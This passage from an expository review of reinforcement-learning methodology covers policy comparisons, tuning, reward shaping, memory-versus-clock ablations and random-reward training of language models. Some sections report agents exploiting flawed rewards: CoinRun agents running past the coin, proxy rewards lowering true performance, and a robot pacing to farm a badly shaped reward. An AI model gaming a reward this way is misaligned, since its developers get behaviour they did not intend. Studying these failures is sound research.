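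| Weight on progress | Against cautious baseline: all / preference | Against second policy with same reward: all / preference | Against undertrained policy: all / preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 / 0 | 2,910 / 0 | 2,691 / 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 / 182 | 2,000 / 0 | 2,001 / 0 |
| 3 | 2,464 / 216 | 1,843 / 0 | 2,006 / 0 |
| 4 | 2,756 / 927 | 2,000 / 0 | 3,000 / 0 |

Two policies with the same reward and the same amount of training still disagreed between 1,843 and 2,910 times. At a weight of 1, they disagreed almost twice as often as policies with different rewards. Researchers can therefore infer little about a reward's effect from the raw number of disagreements unless they also measure how much policies from the same arm disagree.

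The filtered counts were consistent with how the policies drove. The policy with a weight of 1 merged behind the other car, like the baseline, while those with weights of 2, 3 and 4 merged in front. But Gajcin and colleagues compared only one pair of same-reward policies at each weight. If a reward makes both strategies almost equally good, different seeds could well produce opposite preferences, and the filter would correctly detect a preference that the reward did not cause.

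The confidence condition also depends on the units of the reward. It apparently uses the raw predictions, since the largest share from five numbers between 0 and 1 could not exceed about 0.40. If one action leads the other four by 3 points, its share is 0.83. Dividing every reward by 100 would leave the best policy unchanged but reduce that share to about 0.20.

The t-tests probably also overstate the evidence. Several totals in the table work out to exactly two or three disagreements per episode, which suggests that many episodes were near copies. Even with varied episodes, the 927 disagreements between two policies would still come from only one training run per arm.

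### Summaries that people can read

A list of 2,000 disagreement states is of little use to a developer. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2022) groups such states into regions and connects them to their consequences. The result is a *contrastive policy explanation*, which describes a policy by how it differs from another.

Their definition of a diverging state is stricter than Gajcin and colleagues'. The policies must differ in their most probable action, or in how probable it is, and the difference must change what is likely to happen next. This excludes the pillar in the corridor if both ways round lead directly to the same square. To find these states, the program follows one policy and starts a second path whenever the policies diverge, up to a set number of splits. It then trains a classifier that uses simple rules to predict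 where the policies diverge and which actions they choose there, and these rules define the regions.

In a two-dimensional navigation task, the resulting explanation listed three regions where the two policies acted differently. One policy went north instead of east in the first region, and east instead of south in the other two. It collected more reward but spent less time in an area where the user wanted it to stay, a preference the reward did not include. Yao and colleagues let users name such outcomes themselves, and the program reports a difference as unknown when its confidence interval is too wide. They tested the method only on this task and a small artificial one, where a few coordinates or numbered states fully describe the situation. Readable rules would be much harder to obtain for a policy that takes camera images as input.

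Shorter explanations are not always easier to use. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, asked people to predict how an agent would move in a maze. Complete explanations were decision trees that gave the agent's action everywhere. Contrastive explanations gave the action only where it differed from a simple policy that participants had memorized, and otherwise told them to apply that policy. The researchers recruited 87 people and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions.

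They tested every combination of small and large trees. Participants answered significantly faster with the complete explanation when both trees were large and when only the contrastive tree was large. When the contrastive tree was smaller, neither speed nor perceived difficulty differed significantly. The contrastive explanation was never significantly better on any measure, perhaps because participants had to keep a second policy in mind.

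This does not settle whether contrastive explanations help someone compare two arms, because predicting one agent's next move is a different task from finding where two agents diverge. Narayanan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Amitai and Amir in which people were more successful at choosing the better of two agents when they saw a summary of the agents' disagreements than when they saw a separate summary of each agent. A developer who wants to know what a new reward changed has a task closer to this comparison than to predicting one agent's next move.

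### Moving the coin in CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test agents on unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the far left and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. In these levels, an agent that seeks the coin can score the same as one that just runs to the right-hand end.

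Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two strategies by moving the coin to random places in the test levels. An agent trained with the coin always at the end often ran past it to the wall. They then trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin appeared in a random place during training. The more often it did, the less often the agents ran past it in testing. The reward was 10 points for the coin for every agent, so the change in behaviour came from the training levels, not the reward.

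An agent that ignores the coin will still collect it sometimes, because the coin may lie in its path. Langosco and colleagues measured this by recording how often agents would have touched an invisible coin. Even the agents trained with the coin always at the end ran past a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so they were apparently not completely indifferent to it.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later repeated the experiment, varying how far the coin could move instead of how often it moved, and confirmed the main result. Training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level produced an agent that could find coins anywhere, so a little variety in training may be enough.

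*CoinRun* (2023) shows how much a comparison of policies depends on the behaviour measure. A standard agent, trained for 200 million steps with the coin at the end, collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent did not seek out the coin, but was better at avoiding hazards and got stuck less often. Because the collection rate depends on both how well an agent moves and what it pursues, counting how often the agent runs past a coin within reach comes closer to measuring its goal alone.

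### Misspecified rewards and more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the reward. They constructed nine *proxy rewards*, imperfect substitutes for a true reward, across four environments. They then trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward.

The proxies had three kinds of flaw. Some had the right goals but weighted them wrongly, as when a traffic controller should reduce both commuting time and acceleration but its reward gives one of them too little weight. Others used a different quantity to represent the same goal. The rest measured the right quantity over too small an area, as would be the case if the parcel robot were penalised for collisions in the corridor but not in the storeroom.

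Pan and colleagues also varied the agents' capacity. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell while the agents pursued the proxy. In four, the decline included what they call a phase transition, a sudden change in behaviour as capacity increased. A proxy that seems harmless in a comparison using only small models could therefore cause different behaviour in a larger one.

The five cases out of nine do not estimate how often real rewards fail, because Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be wrong.

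### Which tests count towards the reward

In language-model training, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, studied a flaw whose severity they could control. A language model wrote programs to solve competition problems, and automatic tests decided the reward. A slow program can pass tests with small inputs but run out of time or memory on large ones. The reward for a program y was

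R_k(y) = 1 if y passes every test with an input shorter than 10ᵏ characters, otherwise 0

Zheng and colleagues used whole-number values of k from 2 to 6, and a strict version that counted every test. Within each experimental setting, all arms had the same starting model, training problems and hyperparameters. The researchers then evaluated every policy on new problems, using the full set of tests. They distinguished programs that exceeded a time or memory limit from programs that crashed or gave a wrong answer.

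For three of the six rewards, they trained three seeds each at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (7B and 32B). The table compares two of these rewards at 32B after 6,000 steps. It gives means and standard deviations across seeds, in percent, and approximate 95% intervals for the difference, calculated from those means and standard deviations by Welch's method.

| Outcome | Only tests under 10³ characters | All tests | Difference in points |
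|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeded a limit, hard problems | 17.3 ± 1.3 | 8.7 ± 0.9 | −8.6 (−11 to −6) |
| Wrong answer or crash, hard problems | 37.5 ± 0.7 | 49.0 ± 3.3 | +11.5 (+4 to +19) |
| Solved | 61.7 ± 0.5 | 61.6 ± 0.2 | −0.1 (−1.2 to +1.0) |

The choice of tests did not change the share of problems solved, but the strict reward halved the number of programs that were too slow or used too much memory and increased the number that were wrong.

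The solved rates probably cover problems of all difficulties, although a caption labels them as rates for hard problems. On hard problems, the two kinds of failure account for 55% to 58% of attempts, so the model cannot have solved more than about 45%. Together, these failures are 2.9 percentage points more common under the strict reward. Unless unreadable answers made up the difference, the model trained with the looser reward solved slightly more hard problems, but three seeds are too few to establish a real advantage.

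Comparing one loose run with one strict run could not have separated the effect of the reward from that of the seed. Here the 8.6-point difference is more than six times the larger of the two standard deviations across seeds. The pattern also held at 7B.

Zheng and colleagues also trained policies with all six rewards in the graded series, in each of three settings. The table shows how many of their programs exceeded a limit.

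| Setting | Under 10² | Under 10³ | Under 10⁴ | Under 10⁵ | Under 10⁶ | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 153 | 167 | 157 | 158 | 124 | 104 |
| Reasoning with a Python tool | 140 | 139 | 126 | 109 | 99 | 89 |
| Coding agent with a terminal | 139 | 131 | 114 | 89 | 80 | 69 |

With the Python tool and with the terminal, the count falls each time the reward is made stricter. If the reward had no effect, six runs would land in that exact order by chance once in 720 times. With reasoning only, the order is less regular, and the four loosest rewards gave similar counts. Their effects may differ too little to be ranked from single runs.

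Zheng and colleagues also checked whether the labels created the pattern, since a program that runs out of time may contain an error that the time limit hides. They reran these programs with 100 times as much time and asked another language model to judge those that still failed. This reclassified 5% to 32% of the limit failures as wrong answers, depending on the arm, but the trade-off remained.

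The pattern also depended on the model's capability. The 32B model showed the trade-off only on hard problems, while the 7B model already showed it on medium ones. Like Pan and colleagues' phase transitions, this is an interaction between reward and capability. A researcher who tested only the 32B model on medium problems would have missed it.

Zheng and colleagues ran multiple seeds only for reasoning without tools, so the results in the other two settings depend on how single runs ranked. All the experiments are in competitive programming, where small and large inputs give an unusually clear scale of strictness.

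### Choosing the behaviour measure afterwards

Trained policies nearly always differ in some way, as the thousands of disagreements between drivers trained with the same reward show. A researcher who picks out the most striking difference between two policies and then tests it is likely to confirm what she has already seen. If she compares one run from each arm on 20 independent behaviours that the design choice does not affect, the largest difference will average about three times the standard deviation between runs.

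Scores also depend on choices the researcher makes. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, compared DQN and Rainbow on different subsets of Atari games with five seeds per game, and their ranking changed with the subset. Castro also points out that researchers usually train agents on discounted rewards but report undiscounted ones. He recommends stating both discount factors and using the same one to evaluate every algorithm. A comparison of behaviour likewise needs one definition of the behaviour for all arms and a stated set of test situations.

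Researchers often cannot choose in advance which behaviour to measure, because an unexpected behaviour prompted the investigation, as in OpenAI's inquiry into its models' mentions of goblins. A sensible approach is to define the measure using the existing policies, then test it on newly trained ones. This approach also suits automatic searches for distinguishing features, such as Gajcin and colleagues' t-tests.

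In early training runs on two different collections of programming problems, Zheng and colleagues noticed similar pass rates but different proportions of slow and wrong programs. The collections differed in too many ways for this comparison to show why. They suspected the size of the test inputs, so they trained the six new arms on a single collection and varied the inputs that counted towards the reward.

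## From 2023: what else changes when one thing is changed

Zheng and colleagues gave all their arms the same hyperparameters, which is the usual way to keep the context equal. But the same settings can suit one arm better than another, so Engstrom and colleagues chose a learning rate separately for each version of PPO. Changing the reward or the network also tends to alter several things at once, so a researcher may need extra arms to find out which change mattered.

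### Three ways to compare two algorithms

Suppose a researcher trains algorithms A and B at three learning rates and gets these average scores, all of them invented:

| Learning rate | A | B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| 0.0003 | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| 0.001 | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Each at its best rate | 70 | 65 | −5 |
| Average over the rates | 53.3 | 61.7 | +8.3 |

Either algorithm can come out ahead, depending on what the researcher wants to know.

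A comparison at one shared learning rate measures what happens if a developer replaces A with B and changes nothing else. It suits developers who cannot retune, and it needs the fewest runs. But if A is the older algorithm, its users have probably already settled on 0.0003, so a comparison at that rate shows A, but not B, at its best.

Comparing each algorithm at its best learning rate suits a developer who will tune whichever one she adopts, but it makes the tuning procedure part of each arm. Patterson and colleagues describe such a comparison as a test of a system's maximum capability, and they warn that a maximum is hard to estimate from noisy results. Suppose every learning rate has a true mean score of 60 and each measured mean has a standard error of 5. The best of three measured means will average about 64, and the best of ten about 68, so an algorithm tuned over ten rates would look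 3 or 4 points better than an identical one tuned over three. Retraining the winning configurations with new seeds removes this inflation. The tuning budgets should still be equal, because a wider search can also find settings that are truly better.

Averaging over the rates suits someone who will pick a rate from the same range without tuning. The result depends on the range, and without the rate of 0.001, B's average lead falls from 8.3 points to 2.5. Functional ANOVA also averages over a chosen range, so its results depend on that range too.

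### Whether good settings carry over

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, warned that which hyperparameter settings look best can depend on the random seeds used for tuning. They recommended tuning on one set of seeds and testing on another, much as supervised learning researchers keep training and test data separate.

Retuning the losing algorithm has reversed at least one published ranking. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) describe the case in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*. The developers of an agent called SiMPLe tested it on Atari games after only 100,000 actions, and it beat Rainbow, whose settings came from a benchmark with hundreds of times as much training. Another group then retuned Rainbow for the short benchmark, and the result, Data Efficient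 Rainbow (DER), beat SiMPLe. DER was the same algorithm with different settings. For example, it updated its network after every step instead of every fourth, and based its predictions on ten successive rewards instead of three.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested how often such retuning is necessary. They varied 12 hyperparameters of DER and of DrQ(ε), a version of DQN adapted to the short benchmark. They used 26 games, five seeds and two lengths of training, one 100 times the other, for about 108,000 runs in total. For each hyperparameter they ranked the values it could take by final performance, treating values with overlapping results as tied, and checked whether the ranking stayed the same when the agent, the game or the amount of training changed. Their score for a hyperparameter is

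THC = average over its values of (worst rank − best rank) / (number of values − 1)

A score of 0 means that every value keeps its rank, and a high score means that the hyperparameter probably needs retuning. In the invented table, the rate of 0.0001 ranks second for A and first for B, 0.0003 ranks first for A and joint second for B (counted as 2.5), and 0.001 ranks third for A and joint second for B. The ranks therefore differ by 1, 1.5 and 0.5. Dividing each difference by 2 and averaging the results gives a THC of 0.5.

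Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that good settings mostly carry over between the two agents, but mostly not between amounts of training, and not between games. The scores alone are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because they depend on the range from best to worst rank, which tends to grow with the number of conditions. If five values were ranked at random without ties, the score would average 0.4 across two agents and nearly 1 across 26 games. The scores between agents were all below 0.5, which therefore does not by itself show much agreement. Scores would also be highest across games even if games differed no more than agents do.

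The individual results are more convincing. The ranking of batch sizes sometimes reversed completely from one game to another. The best values of Adam's ε, a small constant that keeps the optimizer from dividing by nearly zero, switched order between short and long training. Researchers commonly tune on three to five games and then test on the full set, so they may be comparing two algorithms at settings that suit neither on many of the games.

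### Measuring reliance on tuning

An algorithm can improve its best score and become harder to use. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed reporting both. They first rescale performance within each task, so that the 5th percentile of all the observed results becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. An algorithm's *hyperparameter sensitivity* is then

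sensitivity = (average over tasks of the best score on each task) − (best average score of any single setting)

Suppose an algorithm scores 0.9 and 0.5 on two tasks with one setting, and 0.4 and 0.8 with another. Tuned separately for each task, it averages (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. The best single setting averages 0.70, so the sensitivity is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15.

Adkins and colleagues applied this measure to PPO and six variants that rescale different signals inside the algorithm. They tried five values for each of four hyperparameters, which gave 625 settings, and tested them on five simulated robots. They ran each combination of algorithm, setting and robot 200 times, for a total of over 4.3 million runs. They measured performance by the average return over all of training.

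Three of the variants rescale PPO's advantage estimates, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected. All three raised both sensitivity and the score with separate tuning for each robot. The score rose by more than sensitivity for the variant that standardizes advantages within each small batch of data, but by less for the two that divide by a running range of returns. The score of the best single setting equals the separately tuned score minus sensitivity, so it fell for those two variants. They helped a developer who tuned for each robot and slightly hurt one who needed the same settings for all five. Reporting only tuned scores would have made them look like straightforward improvements.

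None of the six variants both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity. Rescaling the observations may have reduced sensitivity slightly, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell. Adkins and colleagues dropped any setting at which an algorithm diverged in more than 10% of runs. For the remaining settings, they averaged only the runs that did not diverge, so their measure leaves out part of the harm done by a bad setting. The results also depend on the choice of five robots and the range of values, although each variant's position relative to plain PPO mostly stayed the same when any one robot was left out.

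Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity even if one needs only one hyperparameter tuned per task and the other needs a dozen. Adkins and colleagues therefore also counted how many hyperparameters a developer must tune per task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. Plain PPO and one of the variants that divide by a range of returns swapped places in the ranking as more hyperparameters were tuned.

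### Separating a new goal from more frequent feedback

Adding a term to a reward can change the goal, how often the agent gets feedback, and the size of the updates. The parcel robot's step penalty favours short routes, gives feedback at every step, and changes the size of the updates by changing the returns that a critic has to predict. If the penalty shortens routes, any of these changes could be the reason.

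*Potential-based reward shaping* adds frequent feedback without changing which policies are best. The researcher chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number for each state, usually an estimate of how promising the state is. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an attempt that lasts T steps, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

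The potentials of all states between the first and last cancel. If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which does not depend on what the agent did. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states that shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the average potential of the starting state, so the ranking of policies does not change.

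For the parcel robot, let the potential be −0.1 times the distance to the door in squares, with no discounting. Each step towards the door then adds 0.1 points and each step away subtracts 0.1. The direct route has 10 steps towards the door, so it gains 1 point. A 40-step route with 25 steps towards the door and 15 away also gains 1 point. Both routes now return 11 points, whereas with the step penalty they returned 9 and 6.

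The developer can use this as a third arm. If shaping shortens routes about as much as the penalty does, more frequent feedback is enough to explain the effect. If the penalty shortens routes and shaping does not, the change of goal is the more likely explanation. Shaping could still influence which route the robot learns, because without the penalty the reward does not favour any delivery within 100 steps over another. That influence would come from the learning process.

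Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies, and that no other kind of extra reward on transitions does so in every environment. *Robusta* (2021) restates the second part as saying that, for any other form, there is some environment and reward in which every policy that is optimal after the change was suboptimal before it. If the developer rewards steps towards the door but forgets to subtract points for steps away, the direct route earns 10 + 1 = 11 points. A robot that paces back and forth and delivers on the 100th step takes 55 steps towards the door and earns 10 + 5.5 = 15.5 points, so pacing becomes the best policy.

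Small rewards along the way are not necessarily mistakes. With a discount factor of 0.95, a robot that stands still at the depot, where the potential is −1, earns 0.95 × (−1) + 1 = 0.05 at every step. If it stood there forever, the discounted total would be 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1 point, the same as every other policy gains from shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about loops in general. Single moves around a loop may earn positive rewards, but looping cannot raise the shaped return above what the original reward justifies.

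The guarantee has conditions that are easy to miss in code. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that when attempts have a finite length, every final state must have a potential of zero, including when a robot runs out of time. If the developer forgets this, a failed attempt that ends two squares from the door gains 0.8 points and one that ends 15 squares away loses 0.5, so the reward favours failing near the door. Clipping rewards, one of PPO's code-level optimizations, can also prevent the terms from cancelling. Some extensions of the method have turned out to be wrong. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a technique for converting any extra reward into a potential-based one, but later researchers showed that the technique could change the optimal policy.

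Even correct shaping does not guarantee the same result after limited training. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that learning speed still depends on the potential. A shaped and an unshaped arm have the same optimal policies, but the learning process can differ between them, so they may behave differently when training stops.

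### Three rewards and two ways of planning

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, used shaping in this way. Their agent has to identify one of four hidden targets. It can call six tools, each of which gives an imperfect clue, and then it must answer. A correct answer earns 1 point minus a small deduction for tool use, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The researchers chose a task small enough that they could calculate the best action in every situation.

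The tools were arranged so that an agent does better by planning ahead. In an invented example without costs, there are four equally likely targets in two groups of two. A group test identifies the group, which raises the chance of a correct answer from 25% to 50%, and a second tool then raises it to 100%. A shortcut raises the chance from 25% to 55%, but the best tool to use after it raises it only to 80%. An agent that looks only one call ahead therefore takes the shortcut, while one that plans both calls starts with the group test.

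Wu and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, separately on each of three rewards. They ran five seeds per reward and kept the architecture and training budget the same.

- The outcome reward came only with the final answer.
- The one-step process reward scored each call by how much it immediately improved a measure of confidence in the answer, after allowing for its cost. A call received no credit for what later calls achieved.
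- The outcome-preserving process reward added potential-based shaping to the outcome reward. The potential was mainly the probability of the best current answer, reduced for the cost so far, and it was zero at the end.

Before looking at the trained policies, the researchers selected 1,024 situations in which full planning and one-call planning chose different actions. Each planner's choice had to beat its next-best action by a clear margin. The table gives the percentage of situations in which each policy's most probable action matched one of the planners, with standard deviations across seeds.

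| Reward | Matches full planning | Matches one-call planning | Matches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 88.7 ± 1.9 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 3.2 ± 0.7 |
| One-step process | 11.4 ± 2.2 | 86.5 ± 2.0 | 2.1 ± 0.9 |
| Outcome-preserving process | 87.9 ± 2.0 | 8.8 ± 1.5 | 3.3 ± 0.8 |

Both process rewards gave feedback at every step, but only one changed how the policies planned, so frequent feedback alone cannot explain the change. Without the outcome-preserving arm, a researcher comparing the other two arms could not have ruled out that explanation.

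The average return on new tasks was 0.710 with the one-step reward and 0.752 with the outcome-preserving reward. The gap is modest given how much the behaviour differed, partly because the 1,024 situations were chosen because the planners disagreed in them, so they are little guide to how often the planners disagree in ordinary use.

The one-step reward still scores each action differently from the outcome reward, and it gives no credit for later progress. Wu and colleagues separated these two differences by fixing the score for each step and varying only the *credit discount* γ, the weight that later scores receive. In the invented version, the group test is worth 25 + 50γ points and the shortcut 30 + 25γ, so the group test becomes the better first call once γ exceeds 0.2. In the real task, this threshold varies by situation. The second column below gives the share of the 1,024 situations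 in which the reward rates an inferior action at least as highly as the best one.

| Credit discount γ | Reward permits an inferior action | Matches full planning | Matches one-call planning | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.9% | 90.5% | 0.711 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 21.0% | 72.1% | 0.725 |
| 0.7 | 47% | 49.0% | 42.4% | 0.737 |
| 0.85 | 16% | 76.7% | 17.5% | 0.744 |
| 0.95 | 0% | 87.8% | 8.8% | 0.750 |
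| 1 | 0% | 87.9% | 8.8% | 0.750 |

At γ = 1 the step scores cancel as a potential does, and their expected total equals the expected outcome reward minus a constant. The same scores that produced one-call planning at γ = 0 then produce full planning, so the lack of credit for later progress is enough to explain the short-sighted choices. Changing γ also changes what the critic has to learn, but the policies shifted over the same range of γ as the calculated best actions, which is good evidence that they were following the objective.

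The details of the step score affected which strategy the policies most resembled. Wu and colleagues tried 12 versions of the score with no credit for later progress. Some produced policies closest to one-call planning, and others produced policies closest to a rule that reduces uncertainty as fast as possible. None produced policies closest to full planning.

They also checked whether the policies simply extracted different information from the clues. A linear decoder, which reads information from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, recovered the probabilities of the four targets about equally well from policies trained on the outcome reward and those trained on the one-step reward. When the researchers raised the number of remaining calls from two to four without changing the evidence or available actions, the outcome-trained policies moved an average of 18.7% of their probability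 to other actions, compared with 2.1% for the policies trained on the one-step reward. The two groups had similar information about the targets but differed in how much future calls affected their choices.

In a follow-up with a pretrained language model of 1.5 billion parameters, the outcome reward again led to choices closest to full planning, and the one-step reward to choices closest to one-call planning. The separation was less clear, and this experiment had no outcome-preserving arm. In all these experiments, the agent received exact probabilities for each tool. The shaping arm used a potential calculated from the correct probabilities, which developers rarely have. "Closest to full planning" means that full planning matched the policy's choices best among a short list of candidates, and the network may compute those choices in some other way.

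### A memory advantage that was mostly a clock

Changing an architecture can have similar side effects. In the first part of *Memory or a Clock?*, the LSTM led the memory-free MLP by 25.1 percentage points over 30 seeds. But the LSTM also had 3.9 times as many parameters, and its memory allowed it to count steps. Counting is useful because attempts are limited to 32 steps and because the reward for success at step t is 1 − 0.9t/32, which falls from about 0.89 at step 4 to about 0.21 at step 28. A critic that cannot track the step count has to give the same estimate for the same view early and late in an attempt, which makes its feedback to the policy less accurate.

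The second part of the study used new seeds and longer training to separate the effects of memory, size and knowledge of the time. The *clock* in the table is an extra input equal to the current step divided by 32.

| Arm | Parameters | Seeds | Success on sealed maps | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 11,367 | 20 | 95.0% | Planned |
| Wide MLP with clock | 11,399 | 20 | 91.7% | Planned |
| Last four views with clock, no LSTM | 11,381 | 10 | 74.2% | Planned |
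| LSTM with memory erased at every step | 11,367 | 20 | 67.0% | Planned |
| Small MLP | 2,919 | 10 | 61.9% | Planned |
| Wide MLP without clock | 11,401 | 10 | 65.1% | Exploratory |
| Erased LSTM with clock | 11,495 | 10 | 91.5% | Exploratory |
| Small MLP with clock | 2,951 | 10 | 90.7% | Exploratory |

The LSTM was 3.3 points ahead of a memory-free network of the same size that received the time as an input (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 6.0). The original 25.1-point lead was measured on other maps after shorter training. Under the new conditions, the LSTM led the small MLP by 34.1 points on the ten seeds they shared, so the lead shrank by more than the difference between 25.1 and 3.3.

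Erasing the LSTM's memory at every step, in training and in testing, lowered its score by 28.0 points, with a drop on all 20 seeds. This shows that the LSTM relies on its memory, but not that the task requires memory, because the LSTM could be using it to track the time rather than to store anything the agent has seen. When the LSTM with erased memory was also given the clock, its success rose by 24.1 points on the ten shared seeds, recovering most of the loss.

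The planned wide MLP differed from the small MLP in both size and clock, so the planned arms could not show which of the two closed the gap. The exploratory arms complete a two-by-two design:

| | Without clock | With clock | Effect of clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small MLP | 61.9% | 90.7% | +28.8 |
| Wide MLP | 65.1% | 91.7% | +26.6 |
| Effect of width | +3.2 | +1.0 | |

The study adds width first and attributes 9% of the 34.1-point gap to width, 78% to the clock and 13% to whatever else the LSTM does. Adding the clock first would attribute 3% to width, 84% to the clock and the same 13% to the rest. The order makes little difference here because width and the clock hardly interact.

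#### Tuning, sealed maps and the probe

A new architecture may need a new learning rate. The study tested three rates for the wide MLP with clock and for the four-view network, using three tuning seeds that it excluded from every evaluation, as Eimer and colleagues had recommended. It chose the rate with the highest average success over training, a criterion fixed in advance. This was the original rate for the wide MLP and a lower one for the four-view network. The LSTM kept the original rate without a search, so its lead over the wide MLP could be somewhat larger than 3.3 points if each network had its best rate.

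The four-view network did 17.5 points worse than the wide MLP with clock, although it received the same clock and more information. This does not show that a short memory is useless, because the network may have needed longer training. Only half its runs had learned the task by the end, and those usually learned it quite late.

The final test used 64 *sealed maps* that no run had encountered and that did not duplicate any earlier map. For each run, the study selected the best saved version of the policy on separate validation maps, then played it four times on each sealed map. The study fixed the analysis before opening the sealed set, which prevents a researcher from choosing the policy version, measure or test after seeing which one gives the preferred answer. The last two exploratory arms came after the set had been opened. Their policies had not trained on the sealed maps, but the researcher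 who designed the arms already knew the main result.

The study also tested whether the LSTM's memory contained the time. It trained a *probe*, a simple linear model, to predict the current step from the network's internal state, and tested it on maps not used for fitting. R², the share of the variation in the step number that the predictions explain, was 0.84 for the trained LSTM. It was 0.52 for the same network before training, because the network's state drifts as inputs accumulate. It was about zero for the erased LSTM, and the current view alone did not predict the time at all. A successful probe does not show that the policy uses the information. The stronger evidence comes from the arms that received the clock, because adding the clock changed the suspected cause and success rose.

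The study added the wide MLP without a clock after looking at 46 of the 80 runs in the main batch, and the other two exploratory arms after the main result. It did not correct the p-values for these three arms for multiple comparisons. Choosing arms after seeing results can produce false positives, but it is unlikely to explain effects of 24 to 29 points that appeared on all ten seeds.

#### How far the result applies

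The experiment covers one task on a small grid, one learning algorithm and small networks. The clock probably matters less when the reward does not fall with time or attempts have no fixed limit, but the study did not test either case. A version in which the agent could see the whole grid was planned but not run. A clock would not replace memory in tasks that require an agent to remember something specific, such as the colour of a key it passed earlier. It is also unclear whether the remaining 3.3 points come from remembering the scene or from keeping time more usefully than the extra input does.

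## 2025–2026: why random rewards improved some language models

Developers often measure the effect of RLVR by testing a language model before and after training. If the model solves 49% of a set of problems before training and 79% after, the 30-point gain may not be due entirely to the reward for correct answers, because the trained model has also been through hundreds of updates with a particular prompt and algorithm. The comparison lacks an arm that gets the same training with a reward unrelated to correctness.

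### Five rewards for one model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) added that arm in *Spurious Rewards*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's language model specialized for mathematics, and tested it on the 500 problems in MATH-500. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of them. The table shows its gain in percentage points with each of five rewards. The gains after 150 steps come from the accuracies the paper reports for that step.

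| An answer earns 1 point if | Gain after 150 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| It is correct | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| It matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| It matches a common answer that is wrong | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| A virtual coin lands heads | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| It puts something in the required answer box | 22.0 | 13.8 |

The model trained with rewards for correct answers scored 29.1 points higher than the untrained model and 7.7 points higher than the model trained with random rewards. The 7.7-point difference is the effect of rewarding correctness, at least for this model, test and length of training. After 150 steps, the same difference was 13.2 points, because random rewards worked more slowly.

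The gain from random rewards is better established than the 7.7-point difference. Shao and colleagues show only one learning curve per reward in the main comparison, so we can't tell from it how much the difference would vary between runs. But they also varied the chance of a reward from 0.1% to 70%, and accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points each time. With a chance of zero, every answer gets the same reward and GRPO has nothing to learn from. The arm with wrong answers is harder to interpret because its training data also differed, containing only the problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong.

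Random rewards did little for Meta's Llama models or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Only correct rewards clearly improved OLMo2-7B. A researcher who had tested only Qwen might have concluded that it hardly matters whether the reward tracks correctness, the opposite of what they would have concluded from OLMo alone.

The starting score of 49.4% is questionable. When Shao and colleagues put meaningless Latin placeholder text in the prompt, the untrained Qwen model solved 68.8%, 19.4 points more. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the untrained model did much better without its official chat template, the standard text that marks where a user's message begins and ends. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to the level it could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu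 compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues', with official or standardized results and found discrepancies. A low starting score inflates the gain in every arm but does not affect the difference between correct and random rewards, because both arms started from the same model and prompt.

### How random rewards can change a policy

GRPO compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers in its group, so the improvement from random rewards can't be explained by most of the rewarded answers happening to be correct. If 12 of 16 answers are correct, coin flips will reward about six of the correct answers and leave about six unrewarded. GRPO makes the rewarded ones more probable and the unrewarded ones less probable, and on average these effects cancel.

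*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that replacing the program that checks answers, while keeping all the random draws the same, would leave every step of training with random rewards unchanged, because that training doesn't use the program. Any improvement must therefore come from the starting model, the prompts and the way the algorithm turns rewards into updates.

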